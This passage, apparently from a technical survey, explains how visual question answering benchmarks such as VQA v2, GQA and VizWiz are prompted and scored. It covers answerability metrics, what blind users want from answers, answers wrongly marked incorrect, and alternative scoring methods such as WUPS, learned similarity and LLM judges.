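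VizWiz has a separate answerability task, in which a system rates how likely each question is to be unanswerable. The usual measure is average precision, which is higher when the system rates unanswerable questions above answerable ones.

The scoring program sorts the questions by rating and moves down the list. At each point it calculates precision, the share of questions so far that really are unanswerable, and recall, the share of all unanswerable questions that it has reached. The score is

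AP = sum of (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

where Rₙ is the recall and Pₙ the precision at point n. Suppose a list has five questions and the first and third are unanswerable. Precision is 1 at the first question, where recall rises from 0 to 0.5, and 2/3 at the third, where recall rises to 1. The average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or 83%.

Random ratings would score close to 30%, which is roughly the share of questions that are unanswerable. Gurari and colleagues tested a published method that detects irrelevant questions by comparing the question with an automatic caption. Without further training, it scored 30.6%, barely better than chance. Its developers had trained it on clear photographs paired with mismatched questions, and it had not learned to handle blur or a finger over the lens.

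A network trained on VizWiz with both the image and the question scored 71.7%, compared with 64.0% with the image alone and 49.0% with the question alone. The question is more informative than one might expect, perhaps because some things are easier to photograph well than others. A blurred photograph still shows the colour of a shirt, but it makes an expiry date unreadable.

Le and colleagues report 77.0% on the 2020 version for a network that also takes both inputs. They compare it with VWTest, which they call the best entry in the 2020 contest. VWTest had an average precision of 26.84% and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 42.32%. If 26.84% of the questions are unanswerable, a system that rates them all as equally unanswerable gets exactly these scores, since F1 is then 2 × 0.2684 / (1 + 0.2684). VWTest apparently did not distinguish between questions, so beating it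 is no achievement. The 71.7% from 2018 is a better comparison for the 77.0%, though the test sets may differ.

Researchers still use the official labels to test whether generative models decline to answer when they should, as *Lost in Contrast (2026)* does. *From Knowing to Abstaining (2026)* objects that such benchmarks give only a yes-or-no label, without explaining what is missing, and that they usually tell the model to look for unanswerable questions. The first objection is only partly fair to VizWiz, because the ten answers distinguish bad images from missing content, even though the official label does not.

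The second objection matters more. Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, tested six models on 600 VizWiz questions with and without an instruction to decline when necessary. These are the shares of unanswerable questions on which four of the models declined:

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
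| GPT-4V | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 42% | 84% |
| LLaVA | 14% | 74% |
| Gemini | 14% | 51% |

These models are now old, but the size of the change shows that results on this task depend heavily on the prompt. People using an assistant are unlikely to add such an instruction themselves.

The labels don't reliably show which questions can be answered, either. Huh and colleagues also hired 20 people experienced in describing images for blind people, who spent about four minutes on each question. They answered 99 of the 230 questions labelled unanswerable and declined 61 of the other 370. Measured against the official labels, GPT-4V was better than these experts at deciding when to decline, with an F1 score of 73% against 62%. But some of the expert answers counted as mistakes were probably useful ones that most of the online workers had not taken the time to find.

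### What blind people want from an answer

The experts' answers averaged 41 words, compared with 1.7 for the reference answers. Huh and colleagues asked eight blind and low-vision people to compare the two, and the participants chose the long answer 75% more often than the short one. They tended to prefer the short answer for questions about a simple property, such as the colour of a T-shirt. The VizWiz format therefore suits some questions well, but not most.

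Long answers help most when the photograph is bad. The reference answer "unanswerable" gives the person no guess and no reason to try again, whereas an expert might say that the colour suggests a jar of pasta sauce but the label is not legible. Of the experts' answers to unanswerable questions, 58% included an explanation and 27% included a suggestion, such as how to take a better photograph.

In a larger study with 20 blind and 20 sighted people, the blind participants found some of GPT-4V's extra details irrelevant, such as a description of a shirt's surroundings when the question was about its colour. They also disliked being told repeatedly that their photograph was blurry, unless this explained why the model could not answer.

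Blind people cannot check answers against the image, so asking them to rate answers does not solve the problem of measuring usefulness. The blind participants rated answers from GPT-4V, Gemini and the experts as highly plausible, averaging 0.84 out of 1. But sighted people who saw the images rated Gemini's answers as significantly less correct than the others.

The same caution applies to user studies of newer apps, because satisfaction ratings cannot replace a check of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation*, Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 20 blind and low-vision people use an app with a generative model for two weeks. In a first analysis of 60 diary entries from six of them, average trust was 3.75 out of 5 and average satisfaction was 4.15. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*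 (2026) reports that in an earlier diary study, with older apps, only 32% of 316 descriptions were fully accurate.

Inaccurate answers were a leading concern among the 106 people with visual impairments surveyed in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025). Of those surveyed, 87% used AI for visual assistance or would consider it. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, the most frequent error was a description that was correct but lacked the crucial detail. One person learned that a product was "beans" but not which kind. Another person's tool misidentified canned pears as peaches, to which her husband is very allergic.

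VQA accuracy can miss both errors. If four of the ten workers write "beans", then "beans" scores 100%, whether or not the label gives the variety. A dangerous mistake also lowers the score no more than a harmless one.

Garg and colleagues used a stricter test on 1,859 product photographs from the VizWiz collection. A description counted as correct only if it had the right product, brand and variety, and four researchers checked the descriptions by hand. They left out photographs that most people could not recognise.

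| Model | Good photographs | Photographs with quality problems | More than one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

Newer models may do better, but the gap between the columns is strong evidence that a test with clear photographs overstates how well a model will serve blind users. This is the best reason to keep using VizWiz images, even with a different scoring rule.

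The VizWiz score is a weaker guide. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested nine models on the validation split. PaliGemma scored 75.6% and MiniCPM-V-2.6 scored 72.2%, but both had VizWiz questions in their training data. The other seven scored between 40.2% and 65.1%. On 500 questions translated into 34 other languages, PaliGemma fell to 16.9%, the lowest score, and MiniCPM-V-2.6 fell to 30.7%. The drop suggests that part of their lead came from learning what VizWiz answers look like. It does not mean that they misread the images, because they often replied in English.

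### From photographs to video

A blind person who asks about a single photograph has to guess where to point the camera before taking it. Video lets a system use several views or prompt the person for a better one. The organisers of the 2026 VizWiz workshop have turned to video, as have other researchers, who have built benchmarks from it.

For *VisAssist*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 13,413 videos filmed by visually impaired people. They found that models could not distinguish missing information from poor filming and made up answers as a result. The distinction matters to the person filming, who should hold the camera still if the filming is poor but point it somewhere else if the information is missing. VizWiz workers made a similar distinction in 2018 between "unsuitable image" and "unanswerable".

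*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 530 videos by visually impaired people and 231 that trained annotators filmed to imitate such videos. GPT-5, the best model tested, scored 62.9 out of 100 on answering questions and 51.7 on guiding someone step by step, for example to an object. GPT-5 also graded these answers, so both scores need some caution. It scored only 21.9 on warning people about steps, obstacles and crossings without being asked. People won't ask about a step they don't know is there, so no collection of questions, however authentic, can test whether a model gives such warnings.

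## How generative models are prompted, scored and compared today

The reference answers in VQA v2, GQA and VizWiz are short, so developers ask generative models for a short answer, then clean up or shorten the output before comparing it with the references. They do both in different ways, so a model can have several scores on the same benchmark.

### One answer from start to finish

EvalScope's *VQAv2*, a documentation page for a program that runs benchmarks, includes a VQA v2 item with the question "Where is he looking?" Seven of the ten people who answered wrote "down". The others wrote "table", "at table" and "skateboard". A typical evaluation of this item has five steps:

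1. The evaluation program sends the model the image and the question, followed by an instruction such as "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." This is the short-answer prompt.
2. The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable next token.
3. Suppose the model writes "Down." The program changes the capital letter and removes the period.
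4. The result, "down", matches seven reference answers, so it scores 100% under VQA accuracy.
5. The program repeats this for every item and averages the scores.

LLaVA's *Evaluation* guide recommends greedy decoding because it makes results reproducible. Other methods pick tokens partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Some variation can remain even with greedy decoding. lmms-eval's *Task Configuration* warns that LLaVA and some other models score differently depending on how many items they process at once, and recommends one at a time for final results. Tiny rounding differences probably cause this by changing which token is most probable.

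Evaluation programs also limit the length of the answer. The example settings in the same documentation stop the model after 16 tokens, which is enough for a short answer such as "down" but would cut off a model that writes out its reasoning first. Even with a higher limit, reasoning left in the text would prevent a match. Version 0.7 of lmms-eval, released in February 2026, therefore removes reasoning that the model has marked as such.

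### Where the prompt came from

The usual prompt wording comes from LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). The first LLaVA was good at conversation but did badly on benchmarks that require one-word answers, and it tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions. InstructBLIP, a competing model whose training data included VQA v2, tended to answer too briefly. When asked whether a picture was unusual and to explain in detail, it replied "yes".

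Liu and colleagues blamed this partly on prompts of the form "Q: … A:", which don't indicate how long the answer should be. A model trained on many one-word answers to such prompts may learn to be brief all the time. They also thought InstructBLIP's developers had made the problem worse by training only the part that connects the image to the language model, not the language model itself.

They solved this by adding the short-answer prompt to the short-answer questions in the training data, so the model could learn to answer briefly when it saw the prompt and normally otherwise. Even a partly trained LLaVA followed the prompt to some extent. When asked the colour of a man's shirt, it wrote "The man is wearing a yellow shirt" without the prompt and "Yellow." with it. Both answers are correct, but only the second can match the reference "yellow".

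VizWiz prompts need a further instruction because "unanswerable" is a common reference answer. LLaVA-1.5's VizWiz prompt begins, "When the provided information is insufficient, respond with 'Unanswerable'." This lets the model decline to answer and gives it the exact word that earns credit.

The extra sentence in the prompt may raise scores substantially. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, BLIP-2 scored 19.6% on VizWiz, two versions of InstructBLIP scored 33.4% and 34.5%, and the two main versions of LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.0% and 53.6%. Always answering "unanswerable" would score roughly 30%. The comparison does not separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of a better model, but Huh and colleagues' later test of a similar instruction suggests that the prompt contributed.

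Other developers adopted LLaVA's short-answer prompt. lmms-eval's example settings use it by default, but for Qwen-VL they add only the word "Answer:" after the question. MindSpeed MM's visual question answering code adds LLaVA's sentence to every question. EvalScope's prompt instead calls for "a short phrase" and instructs the model to put its answer on a last line beginning "ANSWER:".

### How much the prompt matters

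Liu and colleagues built LLaVA-1.5 in steps and measured the effect of each one. These are four of the steps, with the score after each:

| Step added | GQA | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 training data | 47.0 | 1197.0 | 27.7 |
| Short-answer prompt | 46.8 | 1323.8 | 26.3 |
| Higher image resolution | 51.4 | 1450 | 30.3 |
| GQA training data | 62.0 | 1469.2 | 30.7 |

(Three other changes came between the second and third rows.) MME consists of yes/no questions, and MM-Vet tests more conversational answers.

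The prompt made almost no difference on GQA, probably because the model had already learned to give short answers from VQA v2. The prompt helped on MME, but the MM-Vet score was slightly lower with it. One would expect that score to improve if the prompt preserved the model's ability to converse. The evidence that the prompt can switch the model between short and long answers therefore comes more from the published examples than from these scores.

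A prompt can matter far more for a model that has not been trained this way. In *Investigating Prompting Techniques for Zero- and Few-Shot Visual Question Answering*, Awal, Zhang and Agrawal (2023) tested versions of BLIP-2, OpenFlamingo, LLaVA and Kosmos-2, keeping each model unchanged and varying only the text around the question. Their templates included the question alone, "Question: … Answer:", and a version that ended in "Short Answer:".

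The best and worst templates typically differed by two to three points, and by about five for Kosmos-2. The bare question consistently scored worst. Some versions of BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo scored 0% on templates that lacked the "Question: … Answer:" form. The same models could answer the same questions with another template, so a score of zero doesn't measure their vision. In three cases out of four, the best template for BLIP-2 was not the one its developers had used.

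Awal and colleagues had a small language model, Zephyr-7B, reduce each output to a short answer before scoring it. This step also removed prepositions and reduced words to their basic forms, so "dogs" could match "dog". Some of the template's effect on scores must therefore have come from changes in the answers themselves, not only from long answers failing to match short references. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their scores, though generating several lines of reasoning and combining the results recovered some of the loss.

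All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. Newer ones follow instructions better, but harmless rewording can still change which items they get right.

### One output, several scores

Suppose a model answers the question about where he is looking with two lines, "He is looking down." and "ANSWER: Down". The score depends on what the program does with them:

| Treatment of the output | String compared with the references | Score |
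|---|---|---|
| Standard VQA clean-up of the whole output | he is looking down answer: down | 0% |
| Final answer extracted, then standard clean-up | down | 100% |
| Final answer extracted, no clean-up | Down | 0% |

The first row follows aagrawal's script, which joins the lines with a space and removes the period but keeps the colon. The resulting string doesn't match any of the reference answers, even though the model gave the right answer twice.

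Scoring programs can also differ in how they use the reference answers. EvalScope reports both VQA accuracy and an exact match against the set of available answers. "Skateboard", which one of the ten people wrote, scores 30% on VQA accuracy. It scores 100% on exact match if one match is enough, as EvalScope's description suggests. "Accuracy on VQA v2" in a paper could refer to either measure.

Scores also depend on how the script cleans up the reference answers. For example, aagrawal's script can reject the correct answer "t-shirt", but another version in circulation would score it 100% because it cleans the model's answer and the references in the same way. Exact match can be just as sensitive to its settings. In one of lmms-eval's examples, the program ignores capital letters, commas and dollar signs but not other punctuation, so "Down" matches "down" but "Down." does not.

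Extracting a short answer from a sentence can introduce scoring errors. One GQA script keeps the text before the first period or comma, then discards everything up to and including "is", "are", "a", "an" or "the". This correctly reduces "The shirt is yellow." to "yellow", but it reduces "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." to "yellow shirt", which is still wrong if the reference is "yellow". Because the script matches letters instead of whole words, it also finds "is" at the end of "tennis" and cuts "tennis racket" to "racket", so a model that gives exactly the reference answer can be marked wrong.

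A language model can extract answers more flexibly, but the score then also depends on that model. VLMEvalKit's *Quickstart* says the program uses a language model to extract answers if the user has supplied an access key for one. Otherwise it searches the output for strings such as "Yes", "No" or "A", which suits tasks with fixed options. Two people can therefore run the same program on the same outputs and get different results because only one has set a key.

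### Which split the score comes from

EvalScope scores VQA v2 on the validation split, whose reference answers are public. LLaVA's developers mostly use the official tools and servers. For VQA v2, they clean up the answers locally and upload them to the test server. Developers usually report GQA results on test-dev, and may report VizWiz results on either validation or test.

The choice of split makes a large difference on VizWiz. *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (Wang, Yang and Shen, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 50.1% on the test split and 55.6% on validation, while its successor, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, scores 55.2% and 60.9%. The newer model leads by about five points on either split, but its test score is slightly lower than the older model's validation score.

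Wang and colleagues used the validation split for their own results because, they write, the official test challenge was no longer available. They mark these scores with a star but print them in the same column as other researchers' test scores, so a reader who misses the star could mistake a difference between splits for progress.

### Zero-shot scores and scores after training

A zero-shot score comes from a model that has not trained on the benchmark's training split. Training on that split teaches a model the task and the words that people or programs tend to use in the answers. A model may learn to use the word "couch" on GQA or "unanswerable" on VizWiz, which helps its score without improving its vision.

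Adding GQA's training data during LLaVA-1.5's development raised the model's GQA score from 51.4% to 62.0%. Learning to answer briefly can't explain much of this gain, because the model had already trained on VQA v2 with the short-answer prompt. It could have learned GQA's fixed vocabulary and the unusual style of its generated questions, or improved at spatial relations and other skills that GQA tests, or both. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

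GQA's questions and answers seem to have helped the model more than familiarity with the images they were based on. Before adding GQA, Liu and colleagues had added data on image regions, including some from Visual Genome, the dataset behind GQA's scene graphs. That step raised the GQA score only from 50.0% to 50.3%. The comparison is rough because the region data covered different tasks.

Liu and colleagues star every score from a model trained on the benchmark's training images or answers. LLaVA-1.5's scores on VQA v2 and GQA are starred, while its VizWiz score is zero-shot. Its 78.5% on VQA v2 and 50.0% on VizWiz therefore differ in training condition as well as benchmark. In the same table, PaLI-X, a much larger model, scored 86.1% on VQA v2, 72.1% on GQA and 70.9% on VizWiz, but it was trained for all three.

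Leaderboard websites often list both kinds of score in one column. They are useful for finding papers, but the ranking itself can be misleading.

### Recent scores

The scores below come from papers published in 2025 and 2026. The VQA v2 validation rows are from *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), in which Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues tested their own model and twelve others with VLMEvalKit.

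| Benchmark | Model | Score | Split | Trained on this benchmark? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | Molmo2-4B | 85.3% | Validation | Not marked | Shapourian and colleagues |
| VQA v2 | Qwen3.5-4B | 80.4% | Validation | Not marked | Shapourian and colleagues |
| VQA v2 | ZAYA1-VL-8B | 80.0% | Validation | Not marked | Shapourian and colleagues |
| VQA v2 | InternVL3.5-4B | 76.4% | Validation | Not marked | Shapourian and colleagues |
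| VQA v2 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.5% | Test-dev | Yes | Wang and colleagues |
| GQA | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 62.5% | Test-dev | Not marked | Wang and colleagues |
| GQA | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.9% | Test-dev | Yes | Wang and colleagues |
| VizWiz | PaliGemma | 75.6% | Validation | Yes | Karamolegkou and colleagues |
| VizWiz | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.6% | Validation | No | Wang and colleagues |

"Not marked" means the source's results table does not show whether the model had trained on the benchmark. These are all fairly small open models, and the two LLaVA models are old, so these scores are not the best possible.

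Models can rank very differently on VQA v2 than on tests of other abilities. Among the thirteen models that Shapourian and colleagues compare, MolmoE-8B is third on VQA v2, with 82.8%, and last on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, with 39.1%. InternVL3.5-4B is twelfth on VQA v2 and third on MathVista, with 72.8%. Some disagreement is natural because the two benchmarks test different skills. But the VQA v2 ranking may also reflect which models have learned the benchmark's answer style, and this is hard to rule out because information on training is missing.

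The thirteen scores on VQA v2 lie between 73.6% and 85.3%, a much narrower range than on MathVista, where they run from 39.1% to 82.3%. Some models are near or above the human score of about 81%, which is limited by differences in wording.

Running every model through one program makes the comparison fairer, but a program can suit some models better than others. Shapourian and colleagues note that some of their scores differ from published ones, most clearly on the counting benchmark PixMo-Count, where MolmoE-8B scored 45.2% in their test and 79.6% according to its developers. Nine of the 540 test images were missing, which could account for less than two points. Shapourian and colleagues doubt that their prompts caused the gap, because the related Molmo2-4B came close to its published score. The 34-point gap is larger than the difference between most models on the benchmark.

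### Who still uses these benchmarks

VQA v2 is still used to compare small models. The ZAYA1 report, for example, includes it as one of fourteen general benchmarks, alongside tests of charts, documents, counting and reasoning. GQA and VizWiz are not among the fourteen.

Wang and colleagues evaluate LLaVA on all three benchmarks but use none of them for the stronger Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. For those models, they follow what they call the standard protocols, which test reading text in images, interpreting charts and diagrams, and detecting false statements about an image, among other skills. For Qwen3-VL, the tests also cover documents and infographics.

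VQA v2, GQA and VizWiz remain common benchmarks in research on visual token pruning. A vision-language model turns an image into a long series of tokens, which take time to process. Pruning removes the tokens that seem least useful, and researchers use the benchmarks to measure how much accuracy the model loses. Older models like LLaVA-1.5 are convenient for these tests because researchers have already published results on them for many earlier pruning methods.

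Wang and colleagues developed a method that keeps tokens relevant to the question while trying to cover the whole image. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, it gave these results:

| Image tokens kept | VQA v2 | GQA | VizWiz, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 (all) | 78.5% | 61.9% | 55.6% |
| 128 | 76.7% | 60.0% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 59.4% | 59.5% |
| 32 | 74.0% | 58.2% | 59.3% |

With 32 tokens, the model answers about twice as fast and loses only 4.5 points on VQA v2 and 3.7 on GQA, while its VizWiz score rises. With 94% of the image tokens removed, the model may answer "unanswerable" more often, a response VizWiz often rewards. This is more plausible than the model interpreting blurry photographs better. Wang and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they leave VizWiz out of their averages. Breaking the score down by answer type would show whether the model improved on ordinary questions or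 only on those without an answer.

A pruned model can lose fine detail even when its scores on VQA v2 and GQA fall only slightly. When Wang and colleagues cut Qwen3-VL-8B from 1,024 image tokens to 128, its score on DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about scanned documents, fell from 94.5% to 45.3%. LLaVA-1.5 lost only about three points on VQA v2 when they removed a similar share of its tokens. Part of this contrast comes from differences in how the two models process images. But many VQA v2 questions are about large objects and their colours, which a few tokens can capture, whereas a line of small print needs many more.

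## Correct answers marked wrong, and scoring methods that accept them

A generative model can give a correct answer that matches none of the references, even with a short-answer prompt and careful clean-up. If the scoring program marks that answer wrong, the error is called a false rejection. In *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) sorted 400 apparent false rejections by cause. Each answer scored below 50% under VQA accuracy, although at least four of five people had judged it correct.

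The answers came from two generative models, BLIP-2 and PromptCap. The questions came from VQA v2, Visual Genome and OK-VQA, a dataset that often requires outside knowledge. These were the main causes:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several valid answers | 34% | "What are the sticks for?" could be "balance", "pushing" or "skating" |
| Too much or too little detail | 28% | "On the right" and "right" both locate a hydrant |
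| Synonyms | 21% | "No entry" and "do not enter" describe the same sign |
| Broad or bad question | 18% | "Many" is a fair answer to "How many sheep are there?" |

Less common causes included a singular in place of a plural. Some answers had more than one cause, so the shares add up to more than 100%. In 8% of cases, the people who had accepted the answer were wrong.

A list of synonyms and word forms would fix only about a quarter of these cases. Questions with several valid answers are harder, because a valid answer missing from the references may have nothing in common with them.

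Mañas and colleagues collected human verdicts on about 22,100 answers from four models. About 16% were false rejections by the same definition, or 15% if people were wrong as often as in the smaller sample. The opposite error, where people rejected an answer that had scored above 50%, occurred in only 1.7% of cases. The false rejection rate is probably lower for VQA v2 alone, because the Visual Genome questions have only one reference answer each.

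### Human grading when a model changes datasets

False rejections should be more common when a model trains on one dataset and is tested on another, because it has not learned the second dataset's wording. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues tested this in 2022 with two vision-language models of the time, ViLBERT and ALBEF. These are the automatic scores, in percent, for a version of ALBEF that writes its own answers:

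| Trained on | Tested on VQA v2 | Tested on GQA | Tested on VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 72.1 | 50.1 | 19.8 |
| GQA | 50.3 | 64.2 | 12.5 |
| VizWiz | 34.4 | 22.8 | 47.1 |

They then had people grade ViLBERT's answers to about 10,000 questions from each of VQA v2, GQA and Visual Genome, and to 1,440 answerable VizWiz questions. Five people saw each image, question and answer, but not the reference answers. An answer counted as correct if at least four of the five accepted it.

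Human grading raised scores by up to 33.5 points. For example, human graders accepted "kite", which had scored zero because the reference answers were "kites". The gains were usually larger when the training and test datasets differed. They were also larger for the generative version of ViLBERT, which writes its answers, than for the version that chooses from a list. The list version usually scored higher under automatic scoring, but the generative version scored higher on every test set under human grading. Automatic scoring can therefore rank models incorrectly when they word their answers differently.

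In a few settings, human graders gave lower scores than the program did. The four-of-five rule probably contributed, since it gives no credit for an answer that only three of the five graders accept. The graders split three to two on 32% of the questions, so the study may understate how many rejected answers were reasonable.

The gap between datasets narrowed under human grading but did not close, so correct answers marked wrong explain only part of it. On GQA questions whose answer was "no", ViLBERT scored 24 points lower when trained on VQA v2 than when trained on GQA. Differences in wording can explain little of that drop, because there is hardly another way to write "no". Many of the failures were on questions that combine several conditions, such as whether an image contains both bison and zebras.

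The form of the question also affected accuracy. When the answer is "dog", the question in GQA is usually "What animal …?", while in Visual Genome it may be about who is holding the frisbee. The GQA-trained model's accuracy on questions with this answer was 47 points lower on Visual Genome than on GQA.

### A 2026 audit of answers marked wrong

Newer models have the same problem, at least on other short-answer benchmarks. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, July 2026) examined more than 37,000 answers that official scoring had marked wrong. The answers came from six models (four open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), all given the usual instruction to answer in a single word or phrase.

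Ye and colleagues used DeepSeek-Chat as an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer means the same as the references. They gave it the question, the references and the answer, but not the image. People checked 570 of its verdicts and agreed with 97.6% of its acceptances. The judge accepted 95.5% of the answers that people considered acceptable.

These are the results for the open models:

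| Benchmark | Content | Share of rejected answers the judge accepted | Average rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA | Text in photographs | 28–48% | 9.2 points |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 21–32% | 4.9 points |
| DocVQA | Documents | 19–46% | 2.4 points |
| InfographicVQA | Infographics | 7–9% | 2.5 points |
| ChartQA, questions by people | Charts | 7–14% | 2.8 points |
| ChartQA, generated questions | Charts | 0–4% | 0.2 points |

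On ST-VQA, the judge accepted 40% of the GPT-5.4 answers that the program had rejected, and 21% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. One model answered "Air France" when asked which airline a jet belonged to, and the program rejected it because the reference answer was "Airfrance".

The share of rejected answers that the judge accepted varied by answer type. For the open models, it was 39% for answers that listed several things, 36% for those that copied out text, and 21% for numbers, dates and yes/no answers.

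A second judge, from the company Moonshot, agreed with the first on 89.5% of the answers. It accepted 33.7% of them, compared with 31.5% for the first judge, but the pattern across benchmarks was the same.

The order of the open models hardly changed. One pair of adjacent models swapped places on TextVQA and another on DocVQA, and each pair ended up at most 0.2 points apart. This supports trusting large differences between models but not small ones, because the average correction on TextVQA was 4.9 points and the closest two models had been 0.3 points apart.

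Ye and colleagues also reworded the prompts without changing the task. For Gemma3 and InternVL3, the rewording changed whether an answer counted as correct on 2% to 29% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL was far more sensitive. On TextVQA, it scored 25.8% when asked for "a brief, exact answer" and 86.8% when told to "reply with only the short exact answer". The first prompt led it to write long answers, which the program rejected.

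Simple rules recovered some of the lost credit. Stripping extra words from the open models' answers raised the average score by 0.26 points. Accepting more standard forms of the reference answers raised it by 1.06 points without marking any previously correct answer wrong. Together, the two changes added 1.34 points and took about 45 seconds to run on 166,731 answers. But the rules recovered only 17% of the answers that the judge had accepted. Many of the rest were paraphrases or alternative names.

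### What carries over to VQA v2, GQA and VizWiz

Ye and colleagues did not test VQA v2, GQA or VizWiz, so their percentages do not apply directly to these datasets. VQA v2 has many yes/no questions, which leave little room for different wording, and the ten reference answers for each question cover some of the common alternatives. Its false rejection rate should therefore be lower than ST-VQA's.

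VizWiz also has ten reference answers per question, but its users often want text read to them, and the audit found the largest effects on questions of that kind. In one example from the audit, the question asked for the name of a medicine, the reference was "SEPTRA", and the answer "SEPTRA Suspension" was rejected.

Luo, Sampat and colleagues (2021) checked 600 questions from GQA's test-dev split in *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'*. A synonym or broader term for the reference answer would also have been correct for 9.1% of the questions, and its singular or plural form for another 1.0%. A further 7.0% had several correct answers for other reasons. A model could therefore be right and still get no credit on up to 17% of the questions. The share of answers that GQA wrongly rejects must be lower, because models often give the reference answer anyway.

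### Similarity in a hierarchy of words

One remedy is Wu-Palmer similarity, the measure that DAQUAR used. Malinowski and Fritz (2014), in *A Multi-World Approach to Question Answering about Real-World Scenes*, turned it into the Wu-Palmer set score, or WUPS, with the WordNet database as the hierarchy of meanings. The similarity of two words is

WUP(a, b) = 2 × depth(c) / (depth(a) + depth(b))

where c is the most specific category that contains both. Suppose "furniture" is at depth 8 and "chair" and "bed" are both at depth 10. Their similarity is 2 × 8 / 20, or 0.8. *Tutorial on Answering Questions about Images with Deep Learning* (2016) leaves out the factor of 2, but without it a word would score only 0.5 against itself.

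WUPS also handles answers that list several objects. It finds the best match in the reference for each word in the answer and multiplies those similarities. It then does the same for each word in the reference, matching it against the answer, and keeps the lower result. If the reference is "cup, book" and the answer is "cup", the first result is 1, but the second is much lower because "book" has no good match. WUPS therefore penalises answers that leave objects out as well as answers that add wrong ones.

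Malinowski and Fritz chose their cut-off of 0.9 because they found that precise answers needed about that much similarity. The cut-off lowers the score for the chair and bed above from 0.8 to 0.08. "Puppy" and "dog" have a similarity of 0.97, according to the 2025 survey *Visual Question Answering*, so "puppy" still gets nearly full credit for "dog".

Kafle and Kanan object that WUPS gives "black" a high score against "white", and that it works almost only for single words, so it cannot compare "no entry" with "do not enter". There is little evidence on how well WUPS agrees with people's judgments. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues expected it to be more robust than string matching, but left testing this to future work.

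### Lists of alternative answers

Luo and colleagues kept string matching but gave each GQA reference a list of accepted alternatives:

1. They collected candidates for each reference from WordNet, another database called ConceptNet, and two kinds of word embedding.
2. They took 50 sentences that contained the reference and replaced it with the candidate.
3. A language model estimated, from 0 to 1, how far each original sentence implied the new one.
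4. They averaged the 50 estimates, dropped candidates below 0.5 and kept the best six answers.

The score for an answer on the list is its average. The list for "batter" includes "batsman", "hitter" and "player". The sentence test is meant to remove bad candidates, such as "man" for "woman", which one of the embeddings produced.

Scoring with these lists raised the GQA score of LXMERT, a 2019 model, from 60.1% to 64.6%. Its VQA v2 score rose only from 70.0% to 70.8%, as one would expect, because ten people had already supplied answers to each question. When Luo and colleagues also trained LXMERT to accept the listed answers, its GQA score with the lists rose to 65.2%, but its exact-match score fell to 59.0% because exact matching marks the alternatives wrong.

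Three people checked the lists by deciding which alternatives could replace each reference. The lists they approved overlapped with the automatic ones by 80.5%. Because they could only remove entries, this suggests that about a fifth of the automatic entries were wrong, but the check did not measure how many valid answers were missing.

Another weakness of the lists is that they depend on the reference answer and not on the question or image. "People" is on the list for "women", so it earns credit even if the question is which people are wearing dresses.

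### Learned similarity

A model can also learn what counts as the same answer. In *Towards Flexible Evaluation for Generative Visual Question Answering*, Ji, Si and colleagues (2024) trained language models to turn a question and answer into a list of numbers. The score is the similarity between the list for the answer being scored and the list for the reference answer.

These scorers were trained on pairs of answers, some of which should be close and others far apart. "Elephants" and "The animals are elephants" should be close if the question is "What are the animals?" Opposites such as "left" and "right" should be far apart, unlike in ordinary word embeddings.

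Ji and colleagues tested their scorers on answers that five models gave to questions from VQA v2, GQA and two other datasets. They removed exact matches, and three people rated how close each remaining answer was to the reference. The test also included answers rewritten as sentences and references with small changes.

Their best scorer had an average rank correlation of 58 with the human ratings, where 100 means the same order and 0 means no relation. SBERT, an ordinary sentence-similarity model, reached 44, ChatGPT reached 20, and BLEU was slightly below zero. The scorer's training pairs used rewriting methods similar to those used for the altered answers, which may have helped it on those answers, but it also reached 60 on the original ones.

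The effect was largest for mPLUG-Owl, a model that answered only in full sentences. On A-OKVQA, one of the other datasets, it scored 0.0 under VQA accuracy and 69.1 with a learned scorer. LXMERT scored 37.3 and 67.9 on the same two measures, so switching to the learned scorer reversed the models' ranking.

A learned score of 69.1 is an average similarity to which wrong answers also contribute, so it does not mean that 69.1% of the answers are correct. For this reason, Ji and colleagues warn against comparing numbers from different scorers. With a correlation of 58, the scores also often differ from people's judgments, so the method is better suited to comparing models than to judging individual answers.

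### LLM judges

Mañas and colleagues introduced their own LLM judge, LAVE, alongside their study of false rejections. It works as follows:

1. The program removes rare references, those with less than a quarter as many votes as the most common answer.
2. It gives the judge instructions, eight worked examples, the question, the remaining references and the model's answer.
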